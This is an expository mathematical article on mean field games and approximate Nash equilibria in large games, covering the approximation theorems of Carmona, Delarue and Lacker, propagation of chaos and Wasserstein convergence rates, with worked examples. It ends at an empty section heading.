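# Approximate Nash equilibria of large games and their mean field limits: the results of Carmona, Delarue and Lacker

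## What is a mean field equilibrium, and what does it promise players of a finite game?

Mean field game theory is a branch of mathematics about strategic choice in very large populations. It applies when each person has almost no effect on the population, but the state of the population matters a good deal to each person, as when drivers choose routes into a city or producers deplete their oil reserves. Each player considers only the distribution of the population, rather than each opponent, and treats that distribution as unaffected by any one player's choice.

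This simplification is exact only when the population is infinite. Real populations are finite, so the theory's usefulness depends on theorems that connect the infinite game to finite games. René Carmona, François Delarue and Daniel Lacker proved several of the main theorems.

### The game with N players

Player i has a state X_i(t), a number or vector that might stand for a position or a level of wealth, and chooses an action a_i(t) at each time t between 0 and T. The state then moves according to

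dX_i(t) = b(t, X_i(t), m_N(t), a_i(t)) dt + σ dB_i(t).

The function b is the drift, the part of the motion that the player can influence. B_i is a Brownian motion, a continuous random noise that is independent from player to player, and σ sets its size. Mathematicians call such a state a controlled diffusion. The term m_N(t) is the empirical measure, the distribution that puts weight 1/N on each player's current state. Each player wants to minimise the expected cost

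J_i = E[ ∫ f(t, X_i(t), m_N(t), a_i(t)) dt + g(X_i(T), m_N(T)) ],

where the integral runs from 0 to T, f is a running cost and g a terminal cost. The functions b, f and g are the same for everyone. The others enter a player's problem only through m_N, so it matters how many players are in a given place and never which ones. Carmona and Delarue (2012), in *Probabilistic Analysis of Mean-Field Games*, set up the game in essentially this form.

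An example from Lacker's *Mean field games and interacting particle systems* (2018) illustrates the notation. Each of N players wants to finish near the average state without too much effort. Player i's state follows dX_i = a_i dt + dB_i, and the player incurs a running cost of ½a_i² for effort and a terminal cost of (λ/2)(X̄(T) − X_i(T))², where X̄ is the average state of all N players and λ is a positive constant. Lacker's players maximise the negative of these costs.

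### Nash equilibrium, and why it gets out of hand

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies (α_1, …, α_N) from which no single player can lower their cost by changing only their own. In symbols, for every player i and every alternative strategy β,

J_i(α_1, …, α_i, …, α_N) ≤ J_i(α_1, …, β, …, α_N),

with β in the place of α_i on the right. In the flocking example Lacker found an exact equilibrium:

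a_i = (1 − 1/N)(X̄ − X_i) / (1/λ + (1 − 1/N²)(T − t)).

Each player steers toward the current average, and for any remaining gap steers harder as the deadline approaches.

Formulas like this are rare, and equilibria are usually found through value functions. Player i's value function v_i is the lowest expected cost that player i can still achieve from time t onward. It depends on the states of all N players, since all of them affect what happens next. Each v_i solves a Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation, the partial differential equation that characterises optimal control. This equation contains the other players' equilibrium actions, which depend on their own value functions, so the N equations are coupled, and each has N state variables.

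Suppose 100 players each have a position on a line. With only ten grid points per player, the full grid has 10^100 points, and there are 100 unknown functions to compute on it. *Convergence for linear quadratic potential mean field games* (Cecchin and Dianetti, 2026) gives this curse of dimensionality as the reason for working with the mean field limit. The flocking game avoids the problem only because a quadratic guess happens to solve all the equations at once.

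Another obstacle is that no driver has the information that standard Nash strategies require. Huang, Malhamé and Caines (2006) pointed out in *Large Population Stochastic Dynamic Games* that each player would need to know the states and parameters of all the others.

### Settling for almost

An epsilon-Nash equilibrium, or approximate Nash equilibrium, avoids this difficulty by weakening the condition slightly. It is a set of strategies from which no single player can gain more than epsilon by changing only their own. The inequality above stays the same except for "+ ε" on the right-hand side. A player's deviation gain is the most they could save by switching strategies while all others keep theirs. In a Nash equilibrium every deviation gain is zero, and in an epsilon-Nash equilibrium none exceeds epsilon.

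Roy Radner introduced epsilon-equilibria in *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), which is about a few firms competing in a market over a finite number of rounds. According to *On Approximate Nash Equilibria in Mean Field Games* (Djete and Touzi, 2026), he wanted to model approximate rationality, because exact best responses may be unrealistic in such markets. In mean field games the motive is mostly computational. One hopes that epsilon shrinks to zero as the number of players N grows, so that in a large enough game the gain from deviating is too small for any player to care about.

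### Measuring how far apart two crowds are

The standard way to measure how close a finite crowd is to a limiting one is the Wasserstein distance W_p between their distributions. Roughly, W_p(μ, ν) is the least average distance that mass must move to turn μ into ν. Formally, it is the smallest value of (E|X − Y|^p)^(1/p) over all pairs of random variables X and Y with distributions μ and ν, respectively. The p-th root puts the result in units of distance.

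If one crowd has a player at 0 and a player at 1, and another has a player at 0 and a player at 3, the optimal plan leaves the half of the weight at 0 in place and moves the other half from 1 to 3, a distance of 2. So W_1 = ½ × 2 = 1 and W_2 = √(½ × 2²) ≈ 1.41.

By the same calculation, if one of N players jumps a distance d, the empirical measure moves by d/N in W_1, so with 100 players a jump of 2 shifts it by 0.02. Most of the approximation theory relies on this shift being small. It also relies on the law of large numbers, since the empirical measure of N independent draws from a distribution μ converges to μ in Wasserstein distance as N grows. Players in a game influence one another and so are not independent, but in the limit the players in any fixed group behave as if they were, a phenomenon called propagation of chaos.

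### What a player can see

The definition of equilibrium is incomplete until one specifies what strategies respond to. This determines whether the other players' actions can change when player 1 deviates and the others "keep their strategies".

With open-loop strategies, the other players carry on with the same actions whatever player 1 does, because each strategy is a plan that responds to the random noise and the starting states. A closed-loop strategy is a rule that takes the players' current states as input, so when player 1's state changes, the others keep the same rule but their actions change. In the flocking game with 100 players, if player 1 strays by one unit, the average moves by 0.01, and under the closed-loop equilibrium every other player shifts its target by 0.01 in the same direction.

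In large populations, a simpler kind of strategy is needed. A feedback is a rule giving a player's action as a function of time and the current state, and a distributed strategy is a feedback that uses only the player's own state. Basar (2024), in a tutorial on dynamic games, lists these local-state policies and closed-loop policies as separate information structures. Other players may still react when player 1 deviates from a distributed strategy. If the drift b depends on the empirical measure, the deviation shifts their states slightly, and their feedback rules respond to the shift. This makes the closed-loop version of the approximation theorem harder to prove than the open-loop version. Lacker sketches a proof of the open-loop version and describes the closed-loop case as "remarkably much more difficult to prove".

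### The mean field equilibrium

The infinite game replaces the N opponents with a flow of distributions. Carmona and Delarue break the problem into three steps.

1. Fix a flow of distributions μ(t), one for each time from 0 to T. It is a guess at how the crowd will evolve, and there is nothing random about it.
2. Solve the control problem of one player against that flow: minimise E[ ∫ f(t, X(t), μ(t), a(t)) dt + g(X(T), μ(T)) ], where the state follows dX = b(t, X, μ, a) dt + σ dB.
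3. Require that the optimal state has distribution μ(t) at every time t.

A mean field equilibrium (MFE) is a strategy and a flow of distributions such that the strategy is optimal against the flow and produces that same flow, which makes the flow a fixed point.

The flocking game shows how to find a mean field equilibrium. Only the crowd's average position at time T matters in this game, so the guess is a single number z. If the target z is fixed, the optimal action for a player at x at time t is λ(z − x)/(1 + λ(T − t)). If everyone plays this way, the crowd's final average is z + (E[X(0)] − z)/(1 + λT). For example, if λ = T = 1, the crowd starts with average 0, and the guess is z = 4, then the final average is 2, so the guess was wrong. The guess matches the final average only when z = E[X(0)], which is 0 in this example. In equilibrium, each player therefore steers toward the crowd's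 expected starting position.

In the exact equilibrium for 100 players, each player at time 0 closes the gap to the current average at a rate of 0.495 per unit of distance, while the mean field rule uses a rate of 0.5 and a slightly different target, the expected starting point. If all 100 players start at 0 and play the exact equilibrium, their average at time 1 has a standard deviation of 0.1. The mean field rule does not adjust for this random movement of the average.

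The flow must stay fixed during step 2. If it changed with the player's own control, the problem would become mean field control, in which a planner picks one rule for the entire population. Lacker treats that problem separately, and the two problems generally have different solutions.

The mean field problem has a lower dimension than the finite game, because the value function in step 2 depends only on time and one player's state, however large the population. The difficulty is instead that two equations running in opposite time directions each need the other's solution. The Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation of step 2 runs backward from the deadline, and the Kolmogorov equation for the crowd's distribution in step 3 runs forward from the start.

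### Two questions

Two groups developed this construction independently at about the same time. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions named it by analogy with physics models in which each of many identical particles responds to the average effect of the others. Their survey *Mean field games* (Lasry and Lions, 2007) presents the idea through examples from economics and finance in which a very large number of "rational players" have limited information about the game. Minyi Huang, Roland Malhamé and Peter Caines, who came from control engineering and were partly motivated by problems in communication networks, called their version the Nash certainty equivalence principle. Games with a continuum of players who each move only once were already familiar, and *A short course on Mean field games* (Cardaliaguet, 2021) traces them to Robert Aumann and David Schmeidler. The new work treated games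 that unfold over time.

Under suitable assumptions, if each of N players uses the feedback strategy from an MFE, the most that any one of them could save by switching to another strategy tends to zero as N grows. Lacker's version of the theorem assumes, among other things, that the costs are bounded and continuous, and that the drift and the equilibrium feedback are Lipschitz, meaning that their output changes by at most a constant times the change in their input. The theorem covers only the case where one player switches while the others keep their strategies. It doesn't cover a tenth of the population switching together, and it doesn't imply that the outcome is good for anybody.

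The converse question, convergence, is whether equilibria of the finite games, one for each N, approach an MFE as N grows. Lasry and Lions (2006) started with this question, deriving the mean field equations from N-player Nash equilibria in a class of long-run problems.

A positive answer to the approximation question does not imply a positive answer to the convergence question. The approximation theorem turns an MFE into strategies from which no player can gain much by deviating, but such strategies can be far from any exact equilibrium. Suppose each of N players picks 0 or 1, and each player's cost is the share of players who picked 0. Switching from 0 to 1 always lowers a player's own cost by 1/N, so in the only Nash equilibrium everyone picks 1 and has cost 0. In the infinite game, a single player cannot change the share, so both choices have the same cost and every distribution is an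 MFE, including the one in which everyone picks 0. In a game of 1,000 players, everyone picking 0 is an epsilon-Nash equilibrium with epsilon equal to 0.001. Yet every player then has cost 1, the highest possible, and this outcome is far from the exact equilibrium for any N.

This also happens in serious models. Cecchin and Dianetti note that mean field games may have equilibria that are not limits of any sequence of Nash equilibria, and that the finite game may behave very differently from them. Limits of finite equilibria can also fail to be MFE when the costs are irregular enough. *A "trembling hand perfect" equilibrium* (2025) gives an example where the finite equilibria converge to a population split evenly between two points, which is not an MFE. Under more regular assumptions, the limits are at least weak mean field equilibria, whose flow of distributions may be random.

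Proving convergence is also technically harder. The approximation theorem uses the same known feedback function for every N, and its smoothness is known from the start. In the convergence problem, each N has its own equilibrium feedback, which is a function of all N states. Delarue explains in lecture slides published by the Fondation Hadamard that the difficulty arises because these functions are not guaranteed to stay equally smooth as N grows, so one cannot simply pass to a limit function.

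## Why does the approximation work in a game played once?

Much of the difficulty of the dynamic game comes from players reacting to one another over time. If each player acts only once, a strategy is a single action, and the approximation theorem and its converse can each be proved in about a page.

N players simultaneously choose actions a_1, ..., a_N from a set A. Player i's cost is F(a_i, μ_N), where μ_N is the empirical measure of all N actions and F is the same function for every player. Lacker assumes that A is compact (for example, a finite set or a closed and bounded interval) and that F is continuous, so a small change in the action or the distribution changes the cost only slightly. In this setting, an MFE is a distribution μ that puts all its weight on actions that minimise F(·, μ).

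### Limits of equilibria are mean field equilibria

Suppose that for each N, the actions (a_1, …, a_N) form an ε_N-Nash equilibrium, and that ε_N tends to zero. Then every limit of the distributions μ_N is an MFE. Lacker's proof, rewritten in terms of costs, has five steps.

1. The distributions on a compact set themselves form a compact set, so some subsequence of μ_N converges to a distribution μ.
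2. Fix any alternative action b, and let μ_N^i[b] be the empirical measure after player i alone switches to b. Nobody can gain more than ε_N, so F(a_i, μ_N) ≤ F(b, μ_N^i[b]) + ε_N for every i.
3. One player's switch shifts the empirical measure by at most D/N in W_1, where D is the diameter of A. A continuous function on a compact set is uniformly continuous, so replacing μ_N^i[b] by μ_N changes the right-hand side by an amount that tends to zero, whichever player and action are involved.
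4. Average the inequality over all players and let N grow along the subsequence. The result is ∫F(a, μ) μ(da) ≤ F(b, μ).
5. Since b was arbitrary, the average cost under μ is no higher than the minimum of F(·, μ). An average can equal the minimum only if all the weight sits on minimisers, so μ is an MFE.

The theorem concerns pure strategies, in which each player picks a definite action, but a finite game may have no equilibrium in pure strategies. Cardaliaguet proves the corresponding result for mixed strategies, which are probability distributions over actions. If F is Lipschitz and all N players use the same mixed strategy in equilibrium, the limits of these strategies as N grows are also MFEs.

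Neither version guarantees that the whole sequence converges, because different subsequences may approach different MFEs. The whole sequence does converge if the MFE is unique. Lasry and Lions gave a sufficient condition for uniqueness: ∫(F(a, m) − F(a, m′)) (m − m′)(da) > 0 for any two different distributions m and m′. Roughly, an action must cost more when more people choose it. If two different distributions m and m′ were both MFEs, then playing m against the crowd m would cost no more than playing m′, and playing m′ against the crowd m′ would cost no more than playing m. Adding these two inequalities makes the integral zero or negative, which contradicts the condition.

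### From the infinite game back to the finite one

Conversely, if μ is an MFE and the actions X_1, X_2, … are drawn independently from it, then with probability one the first N draws form an ε_N-Nash equilibrium, with ε_N tending to zero.

Player i's deviation gain is F(X_i, μ_N) minus the minimum of F(a, μ_N^i[a]) over all actions a. Lacker replaces both empirical measures by μ. The law of large numbers and the uniform continuity of F make the resulting error vanish for all players at once. The remaining difference, F(X_i, μ) minus the minimum of F(·, μ), is zero because X_i was drawn from a distribution concentrated on minimisers.

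If F is Lipschitz in the distribution with constant L, the same steps give an explicit bound:

ε_N ≤ 2L · W_1(μ_N, μ) + L · D/N.

The first term is sampling error, the gap between N random draws and the distribution they came from. The second is the player's own influence on the crowd. When the list of actions is finite, the sampling error is of order 1/√N, so it is the larger of the two when N is large.

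Under Lacker's assumptions an MFE always exists, by Kakutani's fixed point theorem, but the finite game may have no Nash equilibrium in pure strategies. By the converse, the finite game still has approximate equilibria in pure strategies once N is large.

As the earlier game of picking 0 or 1 showed, an MFE may give only an approximate equilibrium of the finite game. In that game, the problem disappears if players leave themselves out of the share, but it persists in a variant that Lacker leaves as an exercise. Each player joins a club or stays out. Staying out costs nothing, and joining costs r − m, where m is the share who join and r is a number between 0 and 1. A share of exactly r makes everyone indifferent, so it is an MFE. In the finite game, however, members stay only if m ≥ r, and outsiders stay out only if m + 1/N ≤ r. These conditions contradict each other, so no exact equilibrium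 in pure strategies has both members and outsiders. The same holds if players count only the others. With r = 0.5, 100 players and 50 members, an outsider who joined would save 0.01.

### Two choices and three costs

How fast the deviation gain shrinks depends on the shape of the cost function. Suppose players choose between A and B, where B always costs 0.6 and the cost of A depends on x, the share of players who choose A. In each of the games below, A costs 0.6 when x = 0.6, so an infinite population with 60% on A is in equilibrium. In the finite game, let every player choose A with probability 0.6, independently of the others. The best deviation is always to choose B.

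| Cost of A | Deviation gain, N = 100 | Deviation gain, N = 10,000 | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 0.0024 | 0.000024 | 1/N |
| 0.6 + \|x − 0.6\| | 0.023 | 0.0023 | 1/√N |
| 0.6 if x ≤ 0.6, otherwise 1.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | does not vanish |

With the linear cost x, a player who picks A among 100 players expects a share of (1 + 99 × 0.6)/100 = 0.604, because the share includes them. The player picks A 60% of the time, so the average excess over 0.6 is 0.6 × 0.004 = 0.0024. The share varies randomly, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, but high and low values cancel in the average.

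With the kinked cost, deviations from 0.6 don't cancel, because a share below 0.6 raises the cost as much as a share above it. For someone who picks A, the share differs from 0.6 by 0.039 on average, so the gain is 0.6 × 0.039 ≈ 0.023. Both the linear and the kinked cost are Lipschitz with constant 1, so a Lipschitz assumption alone cannot guarantee a bound better than order 1/√N.

With the jump, it no longer matters how far the share is above 0.6. If a player picks A, the share ends up above 0.6 with probability 0.49, and the player's cost is then higher by 1, even if the share is only 0.61. The gain is 0.6 × 0.49 ≈ 0.30, and it stays near that value as the number of players grows because the probability tends to one half. The converse theorem does not apply to this cost because it is discontinuous at x = 0.6.

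The approximation fails here because the players draw their actions independently and the cost jumps exactly at the equilibrium. If exactly 60 of the 100 players choose A, nobody can gain by switching in any of the three games. A jump further from the equilibrium would do little harm. Under the same discontinuous cost, 50% on A is also an MFE, and if each of 100 players picks A with probability 0.5, the deviation gain is only 0.011. This gain shrinks exponentially as N grows, because a share above 0.6 becomes extremely unlikely.

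### Games with a continuum of players

Economists call one-shot games with a continuum of players nonatomic games. Schmeidler proved in 1973 that, under suitable conditions, they have equilibria in pure strategies. Andreu Mas-Colell later described them through the joint distribution of players' types and actions, where a type is a personal characteristic such as a driver's destination. The equilibria in this formulation, called Cournot–Nash equilibria, are MFEs in which players may have different types.

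*Large Games*, a review by Gradwohl and Kalai (2021), lists Salim Rashid's 1983 work among the papers on when large finite games have approximate equilibria in pure strategies. A later result by Yaron Azrieli and Eran Shmaya requires only that no player has much effect on anyone else's payoff, so players may care about more than the distribution of actions. When there are two actions and each player's influence is 1/N, the error is of order 1/√N, according to *Logarithmic Query Complexity for Approximate Nash Computation in Large Games* (2016).

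Gradwohl and Kalai illustrate the theory with a game in which people decide whether to stay home or go out during a pandemic. Going out is less attractive the more others do it. If staying home costs 0.6 and going out costs the share of other people who are out, this is the linear game above, except that players don't count themselves in the share. It is then an exact Nash equilibrium for everyone to go out with probability 0.6.

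When players choose at random in equilibrium, they may still regret the outcome. If 65 of 100 players end up on A in the linear game, each of them could have saved 0.05 by choosing B. That is about 20 times the deviation gain of 0.0024, which is an average over outcomes the player has not yet seen. Large regrets quickly become rare as the number of players grows. With 100 players, some player could save more than 0.1 in about 2.5% of draws, and with 1,000 players in fewer than one in a billion. Kalai's *Ex-Post Stability in Large Games* shows more generally that in large games with independent types and suitably continuous payoffs, all equilibria leave players with almost nothing to gain from revising their actions, even with perfect hindsight.

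Kalai (2002), in *Large Robust Games*, used this to prove that the order of moves hardly matters either. In one example, buyers choose between two computers, and each privately prefers one or the other with equal probability. Buying the less preferred one lowers a buyer's payoff by 0.1, and the payoff also falls by 0.9 times the share of other buyers who chose differently. Everyone buying their favourite is an equilibrium if all buy at once. With two buyers who move in turn, it isn't, because the second would rather match the first. With many buyers, about half will choose each computer whatever anyone sees along the way, so buying one's favourite remains an approximate equilibrium.

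The theorem covers every version of the game in which players may move in sequence, leak information, make commitments or revise their choices. For any ε there are constants K and B < 1 such that, in every equilibrium of every game in the class, the probability that any player ever has an opportunity to gain more than ε is at most K·B^N. The published version, Kalai (2004), calls such equilibria "extensively robust".

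Continuity is needed here too. Kalai considers a population in which one player is an expert and everyone else wants to buy the same computer as the expert. The others may as well toss a coin if everyone chooses at once, but that is a poor strategy if they can see the expert's choice first, however many of them there are. The expert makes up only 1/N of the distribution but determines everyone's cost, so an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can change the cost from 0 to 1. Continuity is needed only near the distribution that the equilibrium is expected to produce. This matches the jump example, where a jump at 0.6 ruins the equilibrium with 60% on A but barely affects the one with 50%.

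### When a finite game lands far from the limit

The limit theorem does not rule out unusual equilibria at a particular N. Lacker and Ramanan (2017), in *Rare Nash Equilibria and the Price of Anarchy in Large Static Games*, calculated how unlikely they are. In their model, each player independently draws a random type, which may restrict the available actions. They show that, with probability one, the distribution of types and actions in equilibrium approaches the set of Cournot–Nash equilibria as N grows. They then estimate the probability that this distribution stays far from that set.

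Suppose A is a road on which travel costs x, the share of commuters who drive, and B is a train that costs 0.6. Each commuter has a 50% chance of living too far from a station to take the train. In a typical large population, about half must drive, and enough of the others join them to bring the share on the road to about 0.6. An equilibrium with 70% or more on the road can arise only if at least 70% of commuters happen to live too far from a station.

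In general, the probability of an unusual equilibrium is roughly e^(−cN), where c is the smallest relative entropy, a measure of how improbable a sample is, among the type distributions that could produce such an equilibrium. Here c = 0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.5) ≈ 0.082. For 100 commuters the formula gives about 0.0003, while the exact probability is about 0.00004. The theorem gives only the exponential rate, so the estimate can be off by a factor of this size when N is moderate. Lacker and Ramanan also show that when such a rare event happens, the population is very likely to be close to the least improbable one that could have caused it. If more than 70% are on the road, the share is probably only a little above 70%.

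This result requires the Cournot–Nash equilibrium to be unique for each type distribution, though the games with finitely many players may have many equilibria. Lacker and Ramanan do not need uniqueness to bound the probability that at least one equilibrium falls in a given closed set away from the limit.

Lacker and Ramanan apply the same method to the price of anarchy, the average cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest average cost a planner could achieve. In the linear two-choice game, the equilibrium cost is 0.6. A planner would put 30% of people on A, for an average of 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.51, so the ratio is about 1.18. Earlier researchers had proved that in traffic games where each road's cost is linear in its load, the ratio can reach 4/3 with infinitely many players and 5/2 with finitely many. Lacker and Ramanan show that, for any fixed linear costs and randomly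 drawn types, the probability that the ratio exceeds 4/3 by any given margin falls faster than exponentially in N. Ratios near 5/2 are therefore very unlikely in a large random population.

Their convergence results are for pure strategies. For mixed strategies, Cominetti, Scarsini and colleagues (2020) prove in *Approximation and Convergence of Large Atomic Congestion Games* that as each driver's share of traffic tends to zero, the random traffic flows in all mixed equilibria approach the equilibria of the infinite game. They also give explicit error bounds.

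Many auctions remain outside Lacker and Ramanan's theory. In a first-price auction, a bidder's payoff jumps from zero to the value of the item minus the bid as soon as that bid becomes the highest. Lacker and Ramanan leave open whether their results hold when payoffs jump like this.

### Finding the equilibrium with particles

Drawing actions from an MFE requires knowing the MFE. Tangpi and Touzi (2025), in *Particle System Approximation of Nash Equilibria in Large Games*, propose a way to compute it when actions are points in ordinary space. They simulate N particles, each standing for one player's action, which move according to

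dX_i = −[∇F(X_i, μ_(−i)) + σ∇U(X_i)] dt + √(2σ) dW_i.

Here μ_(−i) is the distribution of the other particles, and the gradient is taken with respect to the player's own action. Each particle moves in the direction that lowers its own cost. The noise W_i helps it escape local minima that are not global, and the function U keeps it from drifting too far away. The temperature σ sets the strength of both.

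As N grows, the particles behave like independent copies of one random process whose drift depends on its own distribution. Under the paper's assumptions, this process has a stationary distribution m_σ with density proportional to exp(−F(x, m_σ)/σ − U(x)). When the temperature σ is low, almost all of the mass of m_σ lies near the minimisers of F(·, m_σ). Tangpi and Touzi prove that any limit of m_σ as σ tends to zero is an MFE, and that independent draws from an MFE form an approximate Nash equilibrium, as in Lacker's converse.

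They obtain a convergence rate when F satisfies the Lasry–Lions condition and is strongly convex in the player's own action, meaning that it curves upward at least as steeply as some fixed parabola. After a simulation of length t, the W_2 distance between the distribution of one particle and the MFE is at most

C/√N + C·e^(−ct) + C·√σ,

where C and c are positive constants. The theorem as printed has C/N and Cσ, but the estimates behind it bound the squared distance, so only the square roots follow. A simple case confirms this for the temperature. If F = x²/2 and U is also x²/2 plus a constant, the stationary distribution is normal with variance σ/(1 + σ), and its W_2 distance from the equilibrium at 0 is about √σ for small σ. Halving the error therefore takes a quarter of the temperature and, as far as the proof shows, four times as many particles.

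Strong convexity also limits what this rate covers. Against any given crowd, every player has the same unique best action, so in the MFE everyone chooses the same point. If the crowd in each player's cost includes only the other players, N players who all choose that point are in an exact Nash equilibrium for every N. The 1/√N in the bound is then the error of the simulation, and no player in the finite game can gain by deviating.

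## Why do many interacting players behave almost independently?

In the game played once, the law of large numbers applied directly, because the players drew their actions independently. In the dynamic game, each player's drift depends on the others' states, so it takes a separate argument to show that the crowd still resembles an independent sample. This argument involves no optimisation. Suppose every player uses the same feedback rule, good or bad, and nobody departs from it. Substituting the rule into the drift leaves N interacting random motions,

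dX_i = b(X_i, m_N) dt + σ dB_i,

where m_N is again the empirical measure of the states. The drift may also depend on time, which changes nothing below.

### A model that can be solved by hand

Lacker starts with an example from a model of systemic risk:

dX_i = a(X̄ − X_i) dt + σ dB_i.

Each player moves toward the current average X̄ at a speed proportional to the distance, with a positive constant a. Everyone's motion depends on everyone else's, but the average itself is simple. The players above it move down exactly as much as the players below it move up, so the pulls cancel and only the noise remains:

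X̄(t) = X̄(0) + (σ/N)(B_1(t) + … + B_N(t)).

The N Brownian motions are independent, so the noise in the average has variance σ²t/N. With σ = 1, its standard deviation at time 1 is 0.1 for 100 players and 0.01 for 10,000. If the starting points are independent draws with mean m, the average therefore settles at m as N grows, and each player approximately follows

dY_i = a(m − Y_i) dt + σ dB_i.

This equation describes an Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process and does not involve the other players' states. For finite N, some dependence remains. If a = σ = 1 and everyone starts at 0, the correlation between two players' states at time 1 is 0.40 in a group of two, 0.013 in a group of 100 and 0.00013 in a group of 10,000.

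### The limit equation

For a general drift, there is no such cancellation, and one has to guess the limit. Suppose m_N(t) approaches a flow of distributions μ(t) that is not random. Each player then responds only to μ(t) and to private noise, so the players are independent. The empirical measure of many independent players is close to the distribution of any one of them, so μ(t) has to be that distribution:

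dY = b(Y, μ(t)) dt + σ dB, where μ(t) is the law of Y(t).

This is a McKean–Vlasov equation. Henry McKean, building on ideas of Mark Kac, introduced such equations to derive equations of physics from systems of finitely many particles.

The equation is a fixed-point problem like the one that defines an MFE, but without the control problem in the middle. That makes it much easier. Lacker assumes that the starting points have finite variance and that the drift is Lipschitz in both arguments,

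|b(x, m) − b(x′, m′)| ≤ L(|x − x′| + W_2(m, m′)),

and shows that there is then exactly one solution. One can find it by guessing a flow, solving the equation against it, taking the law of the result as the next guess, and repeating.

Because the drift contains the law of the solution, the starting distribution affects how a player moves from any given point. In the averaging model, if half the players start at 0 and half at 2, a player at 0 moves toward 1, but if everyone starts at 0, the same player stays around 0. So one cannot solve the equation separately from each starting point and mix the results, as one could for an ordinary random motion.

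### Pairing each player with an independent copy

The standard proof that the finite system approaches this limit is a coupling argument popularised by Alain-Sol Sznitman. Each player i gets an imaginary copy Y_i with the same starting point and the same noise B_i. The copy responds to the limit flow μ, while the real player responds to the actual crowd m_N. The copies are independent of one another because their starting points and noises are. It remains to show that X_i stays close to Y_i.

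1. Subtract the two equations. The noise is identical, so it cancels, and the gap |X_i(t) − Y_i(t)| is at most the integral from 0 to t of |b(X_i, m_N) − b(Y_i, μ)|.
2. By the Lipschitz assumption, the integrand is at most L(|X_i − Y_i| + W_2(m_N, μ)).
3. Let ν_N be the empirical measure of the copies. By the triangle inequality, W_2(m_N, μ) ≤ W_2(m_N, ν_N) + W_2(ν_N, μ). Moving every player onto their own copy is one way to turn m_N into ν_N, so W_2(m_N, ν_N) is at most the root mean square of the N gaps.
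4. Let R(t) be the square root of E|X_i(t) − Y_i(t)|², which by symmetry is the same for every player. Let S(t) be the square root of E[W_2²(ν_N(t), μ(t))]. Steps 1 to 3 then give

R(t) ≤ 2L ∫ R(s) ds + L ∫ S(s) ds,

with both integrals running from 0 to t.

The unknown R appears on both sides, since the gap now depends on the gaps at earlier times. Gronwall's inequality deals with this. It states that if

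f(t) ≤ g(t) + c ∫ f(s) ds

for all t, where the integral runs from 0 to t, c is positive and g never decreases, then f(t) ≤ g(t)e^(ct). (Lacker's statement omits the condition on g, but the inequality can fail without it.) One can think of f as a debt, g as the total borrowed so far and c as the interest rate. The debt can't exceed what it would be if the borrower had taken the whole sum at the start and let it compound. When g is constant, the proof takes one line. Call the right-hand side F(t). Its derivative is cf(t), which is at most cF(t), so F grows from its initial value g no faster than e^(ct), and f is at most F.

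With c = 2L, this gives

R(t) ≤ L e^(2Lt) ∫ S(s) ds.

The right-hand side no longer contains the interacting players. S measures how far N independent samples are from the distribution they were drawn from, and it tends to zero by the law of large numbers. So each player stays close to their copy, any fixed group of players behaves in the limit like independent copies, and m_N approaches μ. This result is called propagation of chaos. Kac used "chaos" to mean approximate independence, and the phrase originally meant that chaos at time 0 persists at later times. Lacker remarks that people now use the phrase more loosely for the limit theorem itself.

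Gronwall's inequality puts a factor of e^(2Lt) in the bound. With L = 1, this factor is about 7 at time 1 and about 22,000 at time 5. The bound is loose even over short times. In the averaging model with a = σ = 1 and 100 players all starting at 0, the same argument, applied to the averages instead of the full distributions, bounds the gap at time 1 by 0.38. The true root mean square gap is 0.041. Both numbers shrink like 1/√N, so the bound has the right order in N, but its constant is about nine times too large.

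### How far N samples are from their law

Carmona and Delarue used an estimate that they credit to Horowitz and colleagues,

E[W_2²(ν_N, μ)] ≤ C N^(−2/(d+4)),

where d is the number of coordinates in a player's state. It requires E|Y|^(d+5) to be finite. Put through the coupling argument, it yields the same rate for the squared gap between each player and their copy.

Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, improved this estimate. Up to constants, their bound on E[W_2²] is

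- N^(−1/2) if d is less than 4,
- N^(−1/2) log(1 + N) if d = 4,
- N^(−2/d) if d is greater than 4.

The newer estimate also requires fewer moments. For d = 10, a finite moment of order slightly above 2.5 is enough, whereas the older estimate requires one of order 15. Some distributions attain the newer rates, except that the logarithm at d = 4 may be larger than necessary.

The table shows the square roots of both bounds, which are in units of distance, with all constants set to 1.

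| Dimension d | Carmona and Delarue, N = 100 | Carmona and Delarue, N = 10,000 | Fournier and Guillin, N = 100 | Fournier and Guillin, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.32 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.40 |

When d = 4, the newer bound looks worse for 100 players because of the logarithm, and it becomes smaller than the older one only above about 5,500 players.

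The constants in the convergence bounds matter too, and *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance* (Fournier, 2022) gives them explicitly. For a distribution on a cube of side 1, with distance measured by the largest difference in any coordinate, the bounds for 100 samples are 0.33 in dimension 1, 0.68 in dimension 4 and 1.16 in dimension 10. The last bound is useless because no two points of the cube are more than 1 apart. With 10,000 samples, the bounds fall to 0.11, 0.28 and 0.73.

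The source of error depends on the dimension, and in low dimensions it can come from an uneven division of the samples between distant places. Suppose the law puts half its weight at 0 and half at 1. Among 100 draws, the number at 0 differs from 50 by about 4 on average, so about 4% of the weight has to move a distance of 1. That makes W_1 about 0.04 and W_2 about √0.04 = 0.2. Because of the square root, W_2 shrinks like N^(−1/4) in this example, although the imbalance shrinks like N^(−1/2).

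In high dimensions, independent points leave large gaps. Suppose a d-dimensional cube of side 1 is divided into N equal smaller cubes, and N independent uniform points are dropped into it. About 37% of the small cubes will contain no point, and the weight in those must be moved a distance comparable to their side, which is N^(−1/d). With 10,000 points, the side is 0.0001 in one dimension, 0.1 in four and 0.4 in ten. Placing the points carefully wouldn't help much, because in ten dimensions at least half of the cube is more than 0.18 from the nearest of 10,000 points, wherever they are placed. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many players in one dimension and 1,024 times as many in ten.

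### Is the slow rate real?

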